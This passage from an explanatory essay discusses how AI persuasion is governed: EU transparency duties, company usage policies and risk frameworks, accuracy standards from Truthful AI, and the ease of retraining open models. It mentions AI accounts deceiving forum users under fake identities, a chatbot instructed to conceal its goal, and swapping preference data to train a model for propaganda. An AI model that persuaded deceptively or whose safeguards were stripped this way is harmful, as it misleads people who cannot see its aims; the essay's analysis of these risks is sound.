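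The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot. The secret ChangeMyView experiment plainly deceived people by using fake identities, but it would be hard to prove that a changed opinion about a social issue significantly harmed anyone. An AI that tricked people out of their savings would be a much clearer case of significant harm.

The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them but are not legally binding. Three of the duties matter for generated arguments.

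| Duty | Who must comply | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | The company that provides the system | It is obvious |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | The company that provides the system | The AI only helps with standard editing |
| Label AI text published to inform people about matters of public interest | The organisation that uses the system | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

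Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). All three duties therefore now apply to both old and new systems. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL.

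For the human review exception to apply, the European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and check the facts. A quick spelling check does not count. An AI-written article about rescue boats needs no label if a charity's expert properly checks it and the charity takes responsibility for it, but it does need one if the charity posts it unread. A tenant's letter to a landlord needs no such label, whether or not anyone reviews it, because private correspondence is not a publication.

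These rules are weak against persuasion because they mainly require the kind of label that made no difference in the experiments. The guidelines say AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting for, but users would still not know what instructions the agents were given. The EU's separate rules on political advertising require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they use personal data to target people. Those rules do not cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from them.

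AI labels can still be worthwhile if they reduce impersonation and fraud, which the Commission also wants them to do. An experiment on policy opinions is weak evidence of whether a label would stop someone from sending money to a scammer posing as a relative.

### Company policies and risk frameworks

AI companies also set rules for their customers. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. A month earlier, Anthropic had replaced a similarly broad ban with a policy that allowed ordinary political writing but prohibited deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. OpenAI's rule is easier to state, but it also excludes honest campaigners. Anthropic's policy is fairer to them but harder to enforce, because the company has to judge whether a campaign is deceptive. Either company can close an account that breaks its rules, but only if it detects the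 violation.

Risk frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2023 included persuasion among its four main categories of risk. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion and limited the framework to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies, its rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse.

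In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

Both companies were therefore watching mainly for catastrophes, and disagreed over whether persuasion could cause one. A shift of 13 points that mostly fades within a year would hardly count as one on its own. Small effects on very many people might do serious damage over time, but not as a sudden event that a company could trace to one model. These policies are voluntary, and OpenAI's revision shows how quickly a company can change them. Their effects are hard to measure because researchers can't randomly assign risk frameworks to companies.

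### Who decides what is true?

Rules about accuracy need someone to judge accuracy, and that power is open to abuse. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour such rules in *Truthful AI* (2021) but take this objection seriously. A government could appoint sympathetic judges and use them for censorship or propaganda. Mistakes could also become permanent without bad intent if each judgement relied on earlier ones or on AI systems that the same judges had approved.

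Evans and colleagues propose a deliberately modest standard. An AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that current AI systems ought to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. It should still be able to defend an unpopular view, if necessary by first saying that the official judges would probably call it false. The judges should base their judgements on outside evidence and remain open to revising them. Evans and colleagues also suggest having several independent judging bodies, or a decentralised one like Wikipedia, though having more bodies makes it more likely that some group will capture at least one.

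This standard would leave room for most political argument. A model could argue for or against rescue boats as long as it got the number of drownings right. It could argue that Covid-19 came from a laboratory if it acknowledged that the question is open, but it could not invent a document as proof. The hard cases are those where the experts are wrong, which is when the freedom to disagree with them, while adding a caveat, matters most. The standard does much less to prevent true statements that mislead, but a rule strict enough to catch every misleading emphasis would give the judges far more power.

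### The burden on honest campaigns

Disclosure requirements can disadvantage the campaigns that comply with them. In the UK experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest campaign would lose about half its persuasive effect and some goodwill, while one that lied about its intentions would keep both. Evans and colleagues warn more generally that a rule that is burdensome to follow and easy to evade rewards the unscrupulous, so the expected penalty for breaking it has to exceed the burden of obeying it.

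Arguably, no campaign has a right to influence that depends on hiding its purpose. Readers who learn that a message comes from an advocate are sensible to look for the other side. Their reaction might also have been milder if the instructions had not included an order to conceal the goal, which an honest campaign would have no reason to give.

This reply works for disclosure but not for a complete ban on AI campaigning. A large party can hire writers instead, but a residents' group trying to save a library may have nobody else to draft its leaflets. A rule against deception would let the group use the same tools as its opponents.

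### When anyone can adapt a model

Safeguards inside an open model are easy to remove because anyone with the right equipment can download the model and retrain it. Jose and colleagues trained Llama with about 1,000 pairs of articles on a single high-end processor. The same method could train a model to write better propaganda if someone swapped the preferred and rejected articles. In the 2025 political experiments, a small open model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once a second model selected its replies.

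Rules for large companies still matter, because few of their chatbots' users will ever install a modified model. According to the European Commission, the law's disclosure duties also apply to open-source AI systems, though not to those who supply only a component, such as a model. However, an authority has to find the people responsible before it can fine them, and those who run covert networks of fake accounts hide their identities.

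Safeguards on the listener's side, such as a general warning about AI persuasion or a warden, can work without the persuader's cooperation, whoever built the model. But a warden needs access to the conversation, and the user has to think of turning it on. Someone who believes they are arguing with another person on a forum has little reason to do so.
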